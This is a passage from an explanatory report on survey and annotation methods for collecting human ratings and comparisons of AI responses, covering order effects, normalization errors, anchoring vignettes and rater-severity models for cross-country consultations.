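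The poor group result for pairwise choices may be due to the analysis. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, and the 80 choices per person add up to no more than 4,000 for each topic. If the pairs were drawn at random, nearly half would never appear. Sengupta and colleagues scored each item by its average win rate, which doesn't account for the strength of the items it was compared with. A Bradley–Terry model does, and might have done better.

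Their group rankings also used within-person z-scores for the 5-point scale and the slider, so the experiment doesn't show how well raw ratings would have worked.

### Choosing the best and the worst

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each comparative question. A participant sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If she picks A as best and D as worst, her two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

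In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had American crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, using both best-worst scaling and a 9-point scale. They collected the same number of answers in each format, then repeatedly split the answers into two random halves and compared the resulting rankings. The rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.98 with best-worst scaling and 0.95 with ratings. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many answers as ratings to reach 0.95.

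The difference was much larger for confusing phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling but only 0.17 with ratings. Workers also gave a different rating in 37% of cases when they rated 180 of the terms again minutes to days later.

The comparison somewhat favors best-worst scaling, because each answer required reading four terms and making two choices, while each rating required reading only one term. Comparing four long AI responses would take far more effort than comparing four words. Agreement between two halves of the data also shows that the rankings are reproducible, but they could still be wrong, because both halves can share a bias.

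Best-worst scaling also can't show whether people in one country approve of the terms more overall than people in another. A term's score is the percentage of times people chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst. Every set has one best and one worst, so if all terms appear equally often, their scores average zero in every country. Mean-centering removes differences in overall approval too, but the researcher can still go back to the original ratings.

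### When ratings and rankings disagree

Early evidence on AI responses suggested that ratings and pairwise comparisons often give different preferences. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), 13 crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The table compares the preferences implied by the ratings with the direct choices for 500 pairs.

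| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the direct comparison only | 17.5% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Most of the roughly 60% disagreement therefore comes from pairs that were tied in one format but not the other. Still, when both formats produced a preference, the preferences were opposite about a third of the time. Two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of ties and wins would have matched in 33% of cases, not far below the actual 40.6%.

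Much of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one worker's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, the ratings and the comparisons agree 63% of the time. The format could still matter, because pooling several people's answers on both sides should have produced better agreement than checking a single worker's. But the experiment can't separate the two explanations, since nobody used both formats. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators gave both scores and preferences, and the two mostly agreed.

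The format people used to evaluate responses also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated each response separately, the gains were 4.3 points for comparisons and 5 for ratings.

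The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, so these figures may not hold for today's much better models. In a more recent study of aesthetic quality, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) also shows that people can agree more on order than on scores.

Ratings and comparisons can differ even if everyone answers carefully, because some qualities are hard to judge without something to compare them with. Suppose response A to a medical question is clearly written but omits a side effect, while response B is complete but cluttered. If a participant could judge both qualities well, she would give A 9 out of 10 for clarity and 4 for completeness, and B 6 for clarity and 8 for completeness. When she sees one response alone, she can judge its clarity but may not notice what is missing, so clarity counts for 80% of her rating and A scores higher, 8.0 to 6.4. When she sees both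 responses, the omission is obvious, so completeness counts for 60% and she prefers B, 7.2 to 6.0.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Seen together | 6.0 | 7.2 |

If a participant rates response A higher but chooses B, no normalization of her ratings would reverse their order. Bansal and colleagues found some evidence that seeing both responses affects people's judgments. In a further test of 500 pairs, rating responses side by side and rating them one at a time implied different preferences for 58% of the pairs, but they didn't report how often preferences would differ if the same format were repeated. PRISM's participants rated several replies to the same message, so their ratings probably resemble direct comparisons more than isolated ratings do.

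Neither judgment is always better. People who use an AI model usually see only one answer, so isolated ratings may better predict their satisfaction. But for the medical question, the comparison reveals a fault that matters to the patient even if she would never have noticed it.

### What a forced comparison costs

Asking participants to choose between two responses removes personal offsets. It also prevents acquiescence, because there is no statement to agree with, and extreme responding, because every choice counts as one preference. These are strong reasons to ask for comparisons directly when training a Bradley–Terry reward model, which uses only comparisons.

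Asking people to choose between two responses, instead of rating each one, mainly loses information about how good they find each response. If people in one country find both responses excellent and people in another find both unacceptable, the two groups can make identical choices. A developer who trained on those choices would learn which response people prefer but not that people in the second country wanted neither.

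Without an "equal" option, a scale can't record indifference, and an indifferent participant may simply pick the first response. Suppose the first position adds 0.4 to a response's reward in the Bradley–Terry model. Two equally good responses would then split 60 to 40 in favor of whichever came first. Showing each pair in random order removes this advantage on average, but a small distortion remains. If one response's reward is higher by 1, it should win 73.1% of the time, but with random order it wins 72.4%.

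AI judges can have much larger position effects. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare each of 42,000 pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed. This happened in 47% of pairs.

A practical compromise is to ask which response is better and then whether each one is acceptable. The first answer can train the reward model, and the second identifies cases where both responses fail. The yes-or-no questions in *Simple Surveys* initially took only three or four seconds each, but participants were judging images, and AI responses take longer to read. Strict and lenient people also set different standards for "acceptable", so comparing acceptance rates between countries brings back the problem of scale use.

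## Experiments on the order in which responses are rated

A participant who rates dozens of AI responses may rate the same response differently depending on what she has just read. The adjustments described so far can't correct this, because they assume each person's offset and stretch stay fixed. Some can also introduce errors when participants see different responses.

### Six effects and how to recognize them

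| Effect | What happens | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A good response makes the next one seem worse | Ratings are lower than expected after a high rating |
| Assimilation | A rating moves toward the one before it | Ratings are higher than expected after a high rating |
| Anchoring on the first item | The first response sets the standard for the rest | People who began with different responses rate differently throughout the session |
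| Early caution | Participants avoid the ends of the scale at first | Extreme ratings are rare at the start |
| Drift of standards | Participants gradually become stricter or more lenient | Responses repeated later get lower ratings, or higher ones |
| Fatigue | Attention declines | Repeated responses get less consistent ratings, but the changes go in both directions |

"Expected" here means predicted from the quality of the response and the participant's usual level. If an analysis doesn't account for that level, a generous participant's run of high ratings looks like assimilation. The patterns can also have other causes. In yes-or-no tasks, someone who has just answered "yes" several times may answer "no" because they feel one is due, which looks like contrast.

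Mussweiler, in *'Everything is relative'*, proposes that people judge two things as more alike when they look for similarities (assimilation) and as more different when they look for differences (contrast). AI responses may share a style but differ in accuracy, so it is hard to predict whether a response's rating will move toward or away from the rating of the one before it.

### Range-frequency theory

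The psychologist Allen Parducci developed the best-known mathematical account of contrast in the 1960s. His range-frequency theory assumes that people judge an item partly by its position between the worst and best items they have in mind, and partly by how many of those items it beats. The formula is

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1).

J is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1, s is the item's value, and N is the number of items, which are ranked from lowest to highest. *Theories of contextual judgement* puts the weight w at about 0.5.

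Suppose a response is worth 60 out of 100, and two participants have both already seen one response worth 0 and one worth 100. The first has also just read three poor responses, and the second three good ones.

| Responses just before | R | F | Rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 70 |
| 70, 80, 90 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 |

The same response gets 70 from one and 40 from the other, although both have seen the full range.

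Contrast can also reverse how one person ranks two responses. If the first participant then reads responses worth 80, 85 and 90, followed by one worth 65, the formula gives the last response a rating of 60. That is 10 points below her rating of the response worth 60, so a developer who forms pairs from her ratings would record the wrong preference. Comparisons within one person are therefore safe only if she rated both responses in a similar context.

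The theory has support beyond simple physical stimuli. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied it to evaluations of hypothetical students based on their exam scores. Researchers still disagree about the role of rank in some areas, such as satisfaction with pay. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* argues that the studies casting doubt on rank's role were not designed to test it powerfully.

The formula can also explain some drift. In two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, changing how often people saw blue items shifted the boundary of what they called blue, as the theory predicts. Participants who see mostly excellent responses might likewise start calling ordinary ones poor. But the theory doesn't predict assimilation, which is common.

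### Judges, referees and examiners

*Olympic medals as fruits of comparison* (Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner, 2006) examined how the score for one performance affects the next. Medical Xpress (2017) describes assimilation as the usual pattern in sequences, found in gymnastics scores, price estimates, essay grades and judgments of attractiveness. But *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* found contrast at the 2012 and 2016 Games, where divers benefited from following a poor performance. Since even two Olympic sports can show opposite effects, a correction estimated on one kind of material may be wrong for another.

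Early caution has more direct experimental support. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) argue in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that judges avoid extreme ratings at the start because something better or worse may follow. In one of the experiments they review, judges rated a single gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Among those who expected to rate only that one, 57.2% chose "bad" or "good", compared with 25% of those who expected to rate eight. None of the judges had seen another performance, so contrast and assimilation can't explain the difference.

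In two other experiments, students and professors graded videos of oral exams. Good performances never got an A when they came first, but got one 11.5% of the time when they came fifth. Poor performances failed 22.4% of the time when they came first and 30.6% when they came fifth. Early caution therefore makes ratings differ less at the start of a session. If people in one country rate three responses each in a consultation and people in another rate fifty, the first country could look more moderate for this reason alone.

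### Sequence effects in annotation

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these patterns in data collected to train and evaluate language software. In the most relevant dataset, crowdworkers rated machine translations on a 100-point slider, in batches of 100 sentences. At least 15 people rated each batch, all in the same order. Mathur and colleagues standardized each worker's scores and fitted the model

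score = β₀ + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × quality + noise.

A positive β₁ indicates assimilation and a negative one indicates contrast. β₁ was 0.030 for reliable workers, which is small but statistically significant, and 0.192 for workers whose scores had failed quality checks. Among reliable workers, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still settling on a standard at the beginning. Fatigue would more likely have made it rise.

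In a simpler comparison, sentences that followed a highly rated sentence scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poorly rated one. The model's coefficient of 0.030 would predict a gap of about 0.07. The true effect could lie between the two. The simple comparison doesn't control for the quality of the sentence being rated. The model does, but it measures quality by the average score of workers who all saw the same order, so the control already contains part of the effect.

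Averaging over 15 workers only reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.12, because they all saw the same order and so had the same bias. Mathur and colleagues expected little effect on the ranking of translation systems, because each system's sentences appeared at random positions. They were more worried about the scores of individual translations, which developers use to train automatic metrics. Developers also train reward models on ratings of individual responses.

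Two yes-or-no tasks showed the opposite pattern. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, the odds of giving a label were 16% lower in one task and 43% lower in the other if they had just given the same label. Workers may have judged each item in contrast to the one before it, or felt that a different answer was due.

Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, compared repeated ratings of the same sentences, which avoids having to measure quality separately. Annotators scored each sentence of a translated document from 0 to 100, and also scored a second version in which some sentences had been deliberately damaged. Compared with their scores in the undamaged version, intact sentences scored 1.9 points lower on average when they came after a damaged one, and 0.26 points higher when they came before any damage. This looks like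 assimilation, though annotators may also have lost trust in the whole document. The effect did not appear for translations into Japanese or in similar data from 2021.

Some recent studies of AI responses control for order rather than measure its effect. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant collected 620 responses from 10 models answering 62 questions. They rated no more than 60 per session, in an order based on a balanced Latin square, which places each item equally often at each position. Rating all 620 would take at least 11 sessions, so participants' standards could change along the way. The design spreads such changes evenly across the models, but they still affect individual ratings.

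Raters can also improve with practice. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), reviewers' agreement with an expert panel on AI responses rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points between two rounds, to 78.8%. If a study pools both rounds, a response's rating depends partly on when reviewers rated it.

### The same standards but different responses

Even if order has no effect, within-person normalization can hide differences in the quality of what people rated, as in the earlier PRISM example. It can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. Farah and Goran, two more invented participants, would rate any given response identically. Both rate response P at 60. Farah writes in a language that AI models handle badly, so her other three responses are poor, while Goran's are good.

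| | Ratings (P first) | Mean | Standard deviation | Z-score of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 60, 50, 30, 20 | 40 | 18.3 | 1.10 |
| Goran | 60, 70, 90, 100 | 80 | 18.3 | −1.10 |

After z-scoring, Farah appears to love P and Goran appears to dislike it. If each is typical of their country, the researcher reports a large cultural difference in opinions of P that doesn't exist. Mean-centering and ranking produce the same error, while the raw ratings are correct.

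The spread of her ratings causes a similar problem. Farah rates P 10 points above her second response, a gap of 0.55 standard deviations of her ratings. If her other two responses had been worth 55 and 45 instead of 30 and 20, the same gap would have been 1.55 standard deviations. A developer who keeps margins would then treat her preference as nearly three times as strong, although her opinion of the two responses being compared had not changed.

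Z-scoring doesn't correct contrast either. Under range-frequency theory, Farah would already give P a higher raw rating than Goran would, because she compares it with worse responses. A z-score also measures her rating of P relative to her ratings of those responses.

Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found this problem in the rankings of an annual machine translation competition. The organizers convert annotators' scores to z-scores and average them for each system. If the conversion removed only differences between annotators, deleting one system's scores should not change the order of the others. When annotators rated separate sentences and almost every batch included all systems, deleting the scores of the human translations changed the order for 4 of 21 language pairs. When they rated whole documents, a batch had room for only some of the systems, and the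 order changed for 18 of 25 pairs.

Many of these changes were small, such as two close systems swapping places, but others were larger. For English to German in 2020, Knowles lowered only the scores of the human translations. With a mild reduction, one of two other systems scored significantly better than the other, and a larger reduction reversed this result.

Normalizing each batch or session separately is riskier still. A z-score calculated from all of a person's ratings preserves their order, but when each batch has its own mean and standard deviation, a 60 in one batch can end up above a 70 in another. Knowles and Lo found that the rank correlation between an annotator's raw scores and batch-level z-scores usually stayed above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76.

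### What the remedies can fix

Randomizing the order separately for each participant takes little effort and should be standard. It turns sequence effects from a bias that everyone shares into noise, which shrinks as more people rate each response. It won't make Farah's and Goran's material comparable, and researchers can't fully randomize a conversation, because each message depends on the last reply. It also leaves drift in country averages if people in one country have longer sessions, since more of their ratings come from late in a session.

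Practice items that span the range give everyone the same endpoints, as the responses worth 0 and 100 did in the range-frequency example. Without those two responses, the response worth 60 would have been the best of four for one participant and the worst of four for the other, and the formula would have given it ratings of 100 and 0 instead of 70 and 40. The gap would be smaller for real participants, who also remember responses from elsewhere. Practice items therefore greatly reduce the effect of range but don't remove the effect of rank.

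Practice items shouldn't teach people what to prefer. *Response drift across frontier large language models* required participants to agree with expert ratings on at least 80% of the practice items. That rule makes sense when people are grading accuracy, but in an international consultation it could screen out the disagreements the organizers want to find.

Showing several responses together, as PRISM did, lets a participant judge them all in the same context and adjust her ratings before moving on. This mainly helps comparisons within a set, because the other responses still influence the level of each rating. Unkelbach and Memmert report preliminary evidence that judges' early caution disappears when they rate only after seeing the whole series. Waiting to rate long responses demands a lot of memory, though, and people may form impressions along the way.

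Hidden repeats measure drift and inconsistency but don't remove them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label text from research papers, and they gave the same label on 61 and 67 of their 80 repeats. One annotator found 5.6% of the recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labeled on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch. To reduce the chance that people remember their first answer, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) spaced its human rating sessions about a week apart. A handful of repeats isn't enough to measure one participant's drift precisely. If the difference between her two ratings of a response has a standard deviation of 10 points, ten repeats estimate her average drift only to within about 6 points either way.

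Researchers can also put order into the model of ratings:

r = a + b × u + c × t + d × previous rating + e.

Here t is the position in the session, c measures drift, and d measures contrast or assimilation. These effects can be estimated only if different people rate the same responses at different positions, since otherwise a response's quality can't be separated from its position. A straight line for drift would have misrepresented the annotator whose standard jumped between days, so the model should include a separate term for each session.

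PRISM hid the slider's numbers to avoid anchoring, but participants can still remember roughly where they put the slider, and hiding the numbers doesn't prevent contrast effects between responses. Hiding them may also make it harder for participants to rate consistently. None of the experiments described here isolated the effect of hiding the numbers.

When raters might be given unequal material, organizers need to control who rates what. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) gave each professional rater the same number of translated segments from every system. The raters' average scores still differed from the overall mean by up to 20% for English to German and 30% for Chinese to English. Because the workloads were balanced, most of that difference probably reflects the raters. Where people must rate replies to their own messages, Knowles suggests having everyone also rate one common set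 and calculating each person's mean and standard deviation from that set alone. Farah and Goran would then get the same mean and standard deviation, and their ratings of P would stay equal.

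## Calibration questions that separate scale use from opinion

Knowles's suggestion that everyone rate one common set of items can balance workloads and also help separate scale use from opinion. If participants hold the same opinion of those items, any differences in their ratings come from scale use or noise. A researcher can then measure offsets and stretches without assuming that everyone's opinions have the same average or spread.

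Suppose Ana and Ben also rate two reference responses, a clearly bad one worth 10 on the shared scale and a clearly good one worth 90.

| | Bad reference | Good reference | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Ben, if he compresses the scale | 40 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Ben, if he sees little difference between P, Q and R | 10 | 90 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

Ben's ratings of P, Q and R are the same in both rows, and only the references show which explanation is right. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, give a simple formula for the adjusted rating:

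(rating − bad reference) / (good reference − bad reference).

Ana's adjusted ratings are 1, 0.75 and 0.5. If Ben compresses the scale, his are the same as hers. If he sees little difference between the responses, his are 0.63, 0.56 and 0.50, so his preference for P over R stays a quarter as strong as Ana's.

### Anchoring vignettes in China and Mexico

King and colleagues developed anchoring vignettes for questions about people's own lives. An anchoring vignette is a short description of a hypothetical person, whom participants rate on the same scale as themselves. In a 2002 survey, 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"). They then answered the same question about five hypothetical people who lack clean drinking water. Alison, for example, supports an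 opposition candidate who is about to win. Jane thinks voting is futile because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote and suffers in silence.

The Chinese participants reported having more say in government than the Mexican participants did, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. King and colleagues suspected that the two groups had different standards for "some say" and "a lot of say", and corrected for this in two ways.

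The simpler method replaces each person's self-rating with her position among the vignettes. Three vignettes give seven codes: 1 for below Moses, 2 for equal to Moses, 3 for between Moses and Jane, and so on up to 7 for above Alison. Here are two invented participants.

| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Herself | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Second participant | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

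The first participant rates herself higher than the second does, but level with Jane, while the second rates herself above Jane. The recoding therefore reverses their order. The recoding needs no assumption about the shape of anyone's scale, but it loses information when people give vignettes the same rating. If a participant rates Moses, Jane and herself 2, her code could be 2, 3 or 4.

In the real data, the recoding reversed the order of the two countries. About 40% of the Chinese participants rated themselves below Moses.

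The second correction is a statistical model. An ordinary ordered probit, the type of cut-point model described earlier, uses the same cut-points for everybody. It put the Chinese participants 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexican ones, after controlling for age, sex and education. King and colleagues let the cut-points vary with a person's characteristics V, which here were country, age, sex and education:

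first cut-point = γ₁ × V

each later cut-point = the one before + exp(γₖ × V).

The exponential is always positive, which keeps the cut-points in order. The vignettes make it possible to estimate the coefficients γ, because the model gives each vignette the same true level in both countries. With this change, the Chinese participants' estimated level was 0.36 standard deviations below that of the Mexican participants. The cut-point between "no say at all" and "little say" was about one standard deviation lower in China, so people there needed less influence to say they had a little.

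Since the cut-points depend only on measured characteristics, two people of the same country, age, sex and education get the same ones. The model therefore corrects comparisons between groups but does little to correct for individual differences in scale use. Its advantage is that only some participants need to rate the vignettes.

The vignettes were rather close together. In the model, Alison is only 0.66 standard deviations above Moses, while the noise in one person's perception of a vignette has a standard deviation of 0.79, so about 28% of participants would have perceived Moses as having more say than Alison. This makes individual codes unreliable but matters little for country averages.

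Political say has no objective measure to check the result against, so King and colleagues also tried the method on eyesight. People in China and Slovakia rated their own vision about equally, but the Chinese participants did considerably worse on an eye chart. After correction with vignettes, the Chinese self-ratings were 0.46 standard deviations worse than the Slovak ones. The correction went in the right direction, but the eye chart uses different units, so the comparison can't confirm that the correction was the right size.

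### The two assumptions and how they have fared

The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that a person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the question being studied. It fails if she needs more influence to rate herself as having "a lot of say" than to rate Jane that way. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives the same level of whatever is being measured in a vignette, apart from random error. It fails if some people think Alison's story is about elections and others think it is about personal connections.

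The best evidence for response consistency comes from a survey of students in Dublin about alcohol. In *Validating the use of anchoring vignettes* (2011), Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues compared students' descriptions of their own drinking with the number of drinks they reported and with their ratings of fictional students. The working paper, *Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales* (2007), reports that among students who had seven to nine drinks on a typical occasion, 19.6% called their own drinking excessive or extreme, and 19.2% said the same of a fictional student who had seven to ten. Among all students, 38.7% gave that fictional student one of those ratings. Heavy drinkers were more lenient, but about equally so toward themselves and others. A formal comparison of models also favored response consistency. However, the students rated themselves first and may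 have wanted to sound consistent.

In *Slipping anchor?* (2011), Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for older people in England who rated their physical and mental functioning. Their tests rejected both assumptions, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, a study of people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries, also found that both assumptions failed between countries, although vignette equivalence held within some countries, including most of the African ones.

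Passing a test of vignette equivalence is limited evidence that equivalence holds. The test by Bago d'Uva and colleagues rejects equivalence if groups differ systematically in how far apart they perceive two vignettes to be. But if people in one country see every vignette as ten points worse than people elsewhere do, the distances stay the same and the test does not detect the difference. Invariance tests likewise miss a response habit that raises every answer in a country.

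Careful writing can't fully satisfy both assumptions either, because they partly conflict. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* found this in a study of patients' quality of life. Adding detail to a vignette makes it easier for all participants to understand it in the same way, but it can also make the person described seem less like them, and they may then judge that person by a different standard than they use for themselves.

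### Vignettes in an international study of students

The largest trial of the method was in PISA 2012, an international study of 15-year-olds by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Students rated both their own teachers and fictional ones. The most supportive fictional teacher set homework every other day and always returned it before examinations, while the least supportive set it once a week and never returned it before examinations.

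In PISA, students with more favorable attitudes had long tended to do better on the tests within each country, but countries with more favorable average attitudes tended to do worse. Early results suggested that vignettes could remove this contradiction. *Comparisons of student perceptions of teachers performance in the classroom* (2018) found that standards differed between countries, and that adjusting for these differences strengthened the correlations between countries' averages and outside variables.

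*Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) analyzed answers from 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions. Rescaling the answers generally improved measurement invariance when they were treated as ordered categories, but scalar invariance still failed when they were treated as continuous numbers. Rescaling also changed the rankings a great deal. The top five for teacher support were Albania, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore and Indonesia before rescaling, and Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore and Taiwan after rescaling with two vignettes. The link between teacher support and math scores changed from slightly negative (−0.02) to positive (0.10).

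That change is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Between 11% of students (in Russia) and 63% (in Albania) put the teacher-support vignettes in the wrong order, and those students scored about 27 points lower in math. A wrong order allows several possible codes, and He and colleagues used the highest for this analysis. On the original scale, a high number meant less support. If the codes ran the same way, as seems likely, students who misordered the vignettes got the lowest teacher-support ratings their answers allowed. Because these students also scored lower in math, this alone would create some positive link between support and math. The rescaled scores could partly measure how well students read the vignettes.

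The vignettes for teacher support were flawed, He and colleagues point out, because they were mainly about homework, which the questions about real teachers hardly covered. *A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* found that the rescaled answers grouped into different underlying dimensions from the original ones, so the correction may have changed what the scales measured.

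### What opposite statements and repeats can correct

Balanced pairs of statements don't require fictional people. Suppose a participant uses a five-point scale to rate a statement in favor of AI at 5 and its exact opposite at 2. The average, 3.5, shows half a point of acquiescence, as in the balanced questionnaires described earlier. Half the difference, 1.5, estimates her opinion with the acquiescence removed. If she also stretches every answer away from the midpoint, that estimate grows, and researchers can't detect the stretching from the pair. Pairs are useful for agree–disagree statements about how AI should behave, but a single AI response has no opposite to rate.

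Repeated items measure the noise in a participant's ratings, but not her offset or stretch, since a participant who adds ten points to every rating adds them both times. Combined with reference responses, repeats help show whether someone who put the references in the wrong order was careless or really disagreed. Repeating a reference after some time can also reveal whether her standards have changed, which matters for deliberative polls.

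### Rater severity

Examiners have a related problem, since some markers are stricter than others. Many use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how strict each rater is along with the quality of the work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted it to people's ratings of summaries, and separately to ratings by AI models. For neighboring ratings c and c + 1, the model is

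log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold.

Each aspect being rated, such as accuracy, has its own difficulty, and each step from c to c + 1 has its own threshold. If one rater is equally likely to give a summary a 4 or a 5, a rater whose severity is one unit higher would be about 2.7 times as likely to give it a 4 as a 5.

Severity is a kind of offset, and estimating it requires an assumption from outside the data. If raters in two countries rate different responses, adding one unit to both the quality of the responses and the severity of the raters in one country leaves the probability of every rating unchanged. Having them rate some of the same responses solves this only because the model treats those responses as equally good in both countries. If people in one country dislike them more, the severity estimate will include that dislike.

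*Rating the Raters* (2026) shows how easily that can happen. It applies the model to comments that may contain hate speech, where a "severe" rater is one who is less likely to see a comment as hateful. She may have the same view of the comment as other raters but a different threshold for the label. But she may also disagree with them about what hate speech is, which the organizers of an international consultation would want to know.

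The basic model also has no personal stretch, so it can't represent someone like Ben who compresses the scale. More general versions let raters differ in consistency. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes even these for usually assuming that a rater's severity is the same for everything she rates and unaffected by what she rated before.

Interest in such corrections for AI data is recent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring by AI, cites a 2026 paper by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish on correcting human labels for rater effects. Some AI projects instead train raters until they agree. For *SafeTutors* (2026), annotators studied examples of clearly safe, clearly unsafe and borderline tutoring, and had to match at least 80% of the official labels before they could start. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) had two raters score the same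 ten responses and discuss any scores that differed by two points or more. Such training suits a task with an agreed rulebook, but it could hide real disagreement in a consultation.

*PluriHarms* (2026) asked participants to rate the harmfulness of requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. An example marked each end of the scale, with a question about the weather at 0 and a request for help with child trafficking at 100. Participants judged everything in between by their own values. The examples gave everyone the same endpoints, but participants didn't rate them as ordinary items, so their answers can't show whether they used the rest of the scale in the same way. Participants disagreed more at intermediate-to-high levels of harm, and this disagreement could reflect differences in values, scale use or both.

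### Three reference responses for an AI consultation

Organizers could adapt the vignette method by adding three fixed responses to those that participants already rate. Suppose a user pastes in a bus timetable and asks for the last bus that arrives by nine o'clock.

| Reference | What the response does |
|---|---|
| Bad | Names a bus that isn't in the timetable |
| Middle | Names a bus that arrives in time, but not the last one |
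| Good | Names the right bus and gives its departure and arrival times |

People who disagree about politics or religion can still agree on this order. Response consistency is more plausible here than in a health survey because participants compare AI responses with each other, rather than themselves with a stranger. The reference responses should look like ordinary ones and appear in random positions so that participants don't treat them as a test.

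The middle reference lets the organizers check whether a single offset and stretch per country can explain the ratings, which they can't do with only two references. If people rate it halfway from the bad reference to the good one in one country and 80% of the way in another, a single offset and stretch isn't enough. Either people space the scale unevenly, or they disagree about how bad it is to miss the last bus.

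Three ratings are too few to correct one person's scale use. If Ben compresses the scale and each of his ratings has an error of about 6 points, his estimated stretch could easily be 0.14 or 0.36 instead of 0.25. Country averages are much more precise. If offsets have a standard deviation of 8 points and single ratings vary by another 16, 300 people's average rating of a reference has a standard error of about 1 point. The organizers should therefore use the references to adjust country averages and publish the results with and without the adjustment. This adjustment is unnecessary for a reward model trained only on each person's pairwise comparisons.

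A larger sample won't help if a reference is unusual in one country, for instance because few people there use timetables. Several sets of three, each on a different task and shown to a different random group, would reduce this risk. If the sets imply very different corrections for the same country, there is little reason to trust any of those corrections.

### When people disagree about the references

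Calibration questions must be uncontroversial, but the consultation is usually about controversial matters. The way people use a rating scale carries over only partly from one kind of question to another, so they may rate bus advice more generously than answers about abortion. A calibration question about abortion would be closer to the consultation's own questions, but it would measure opinion as well as scale use.

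King and colleagues came across this problem when they considered a health vignette about someone who can run 20 km. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and would have rated that person as less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

A disputed reference can create a false difference between countries. Suppose people in two countries use the scale identically, and both rate a response 50 and the bad reference 10. The good reference gives a patient a frank prognosis, which people in country A rate 90. People in country B rate it 60 because many of them believe a doctor should tell the family first.

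| | Bad reference | Good reference | Response | Adjusted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | 90 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Country B | 10 | 60 | 50 | 0.8 |

The raw ratings correctly show no difference, but after the adjustment people in B seem to like the response much more.

For rules about AI behavior, organizers could ask participants to rate how strongly somebody else holds an opinion. A vignette might describe Maria, who thinks an assistant should never discuss religion with children, even if their parents allow it. Participants would rate how strongly Maria agrees with a rule against such conversations. They can judge this without sharing her view, so differences in their own values affect the ratings less. But response consistency becomes less certain, because people may need more conviction to "strongly agree" themselves than to say that Maria does.

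Using many shared responses doesn't guarantee that disagreements will average out. Suppose people in countries A and B use the scale in the same way and rate six shared responses. They judge two of them alike, but people in B like the other four 15 points less. Matching the countries' averages would add 10 points to every rating from B. This would shrink the real 15-point gap to 5 and make people in B seem to like the first two responses 10 points more than people in A do. Matching the averages on only those two responses would correctly leave B's ratings unchanged.

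Organizers can't tell from the ratings which two to use, because the ratings would look the same if people in B were 15 points stricter, agreed with A about the four responses and liked the other two more than people in A did. King and colleagues object similarly to older methods that rely on questions experts believe are comparable, because somebody has to know which questions those are. To help find out, organizers can ask people in each country before the consultation to explain in their own words what is wrong with each reference. If people in one country complain about the wrong bus and people in another about the tone of the reply, the reference isn't suitable.

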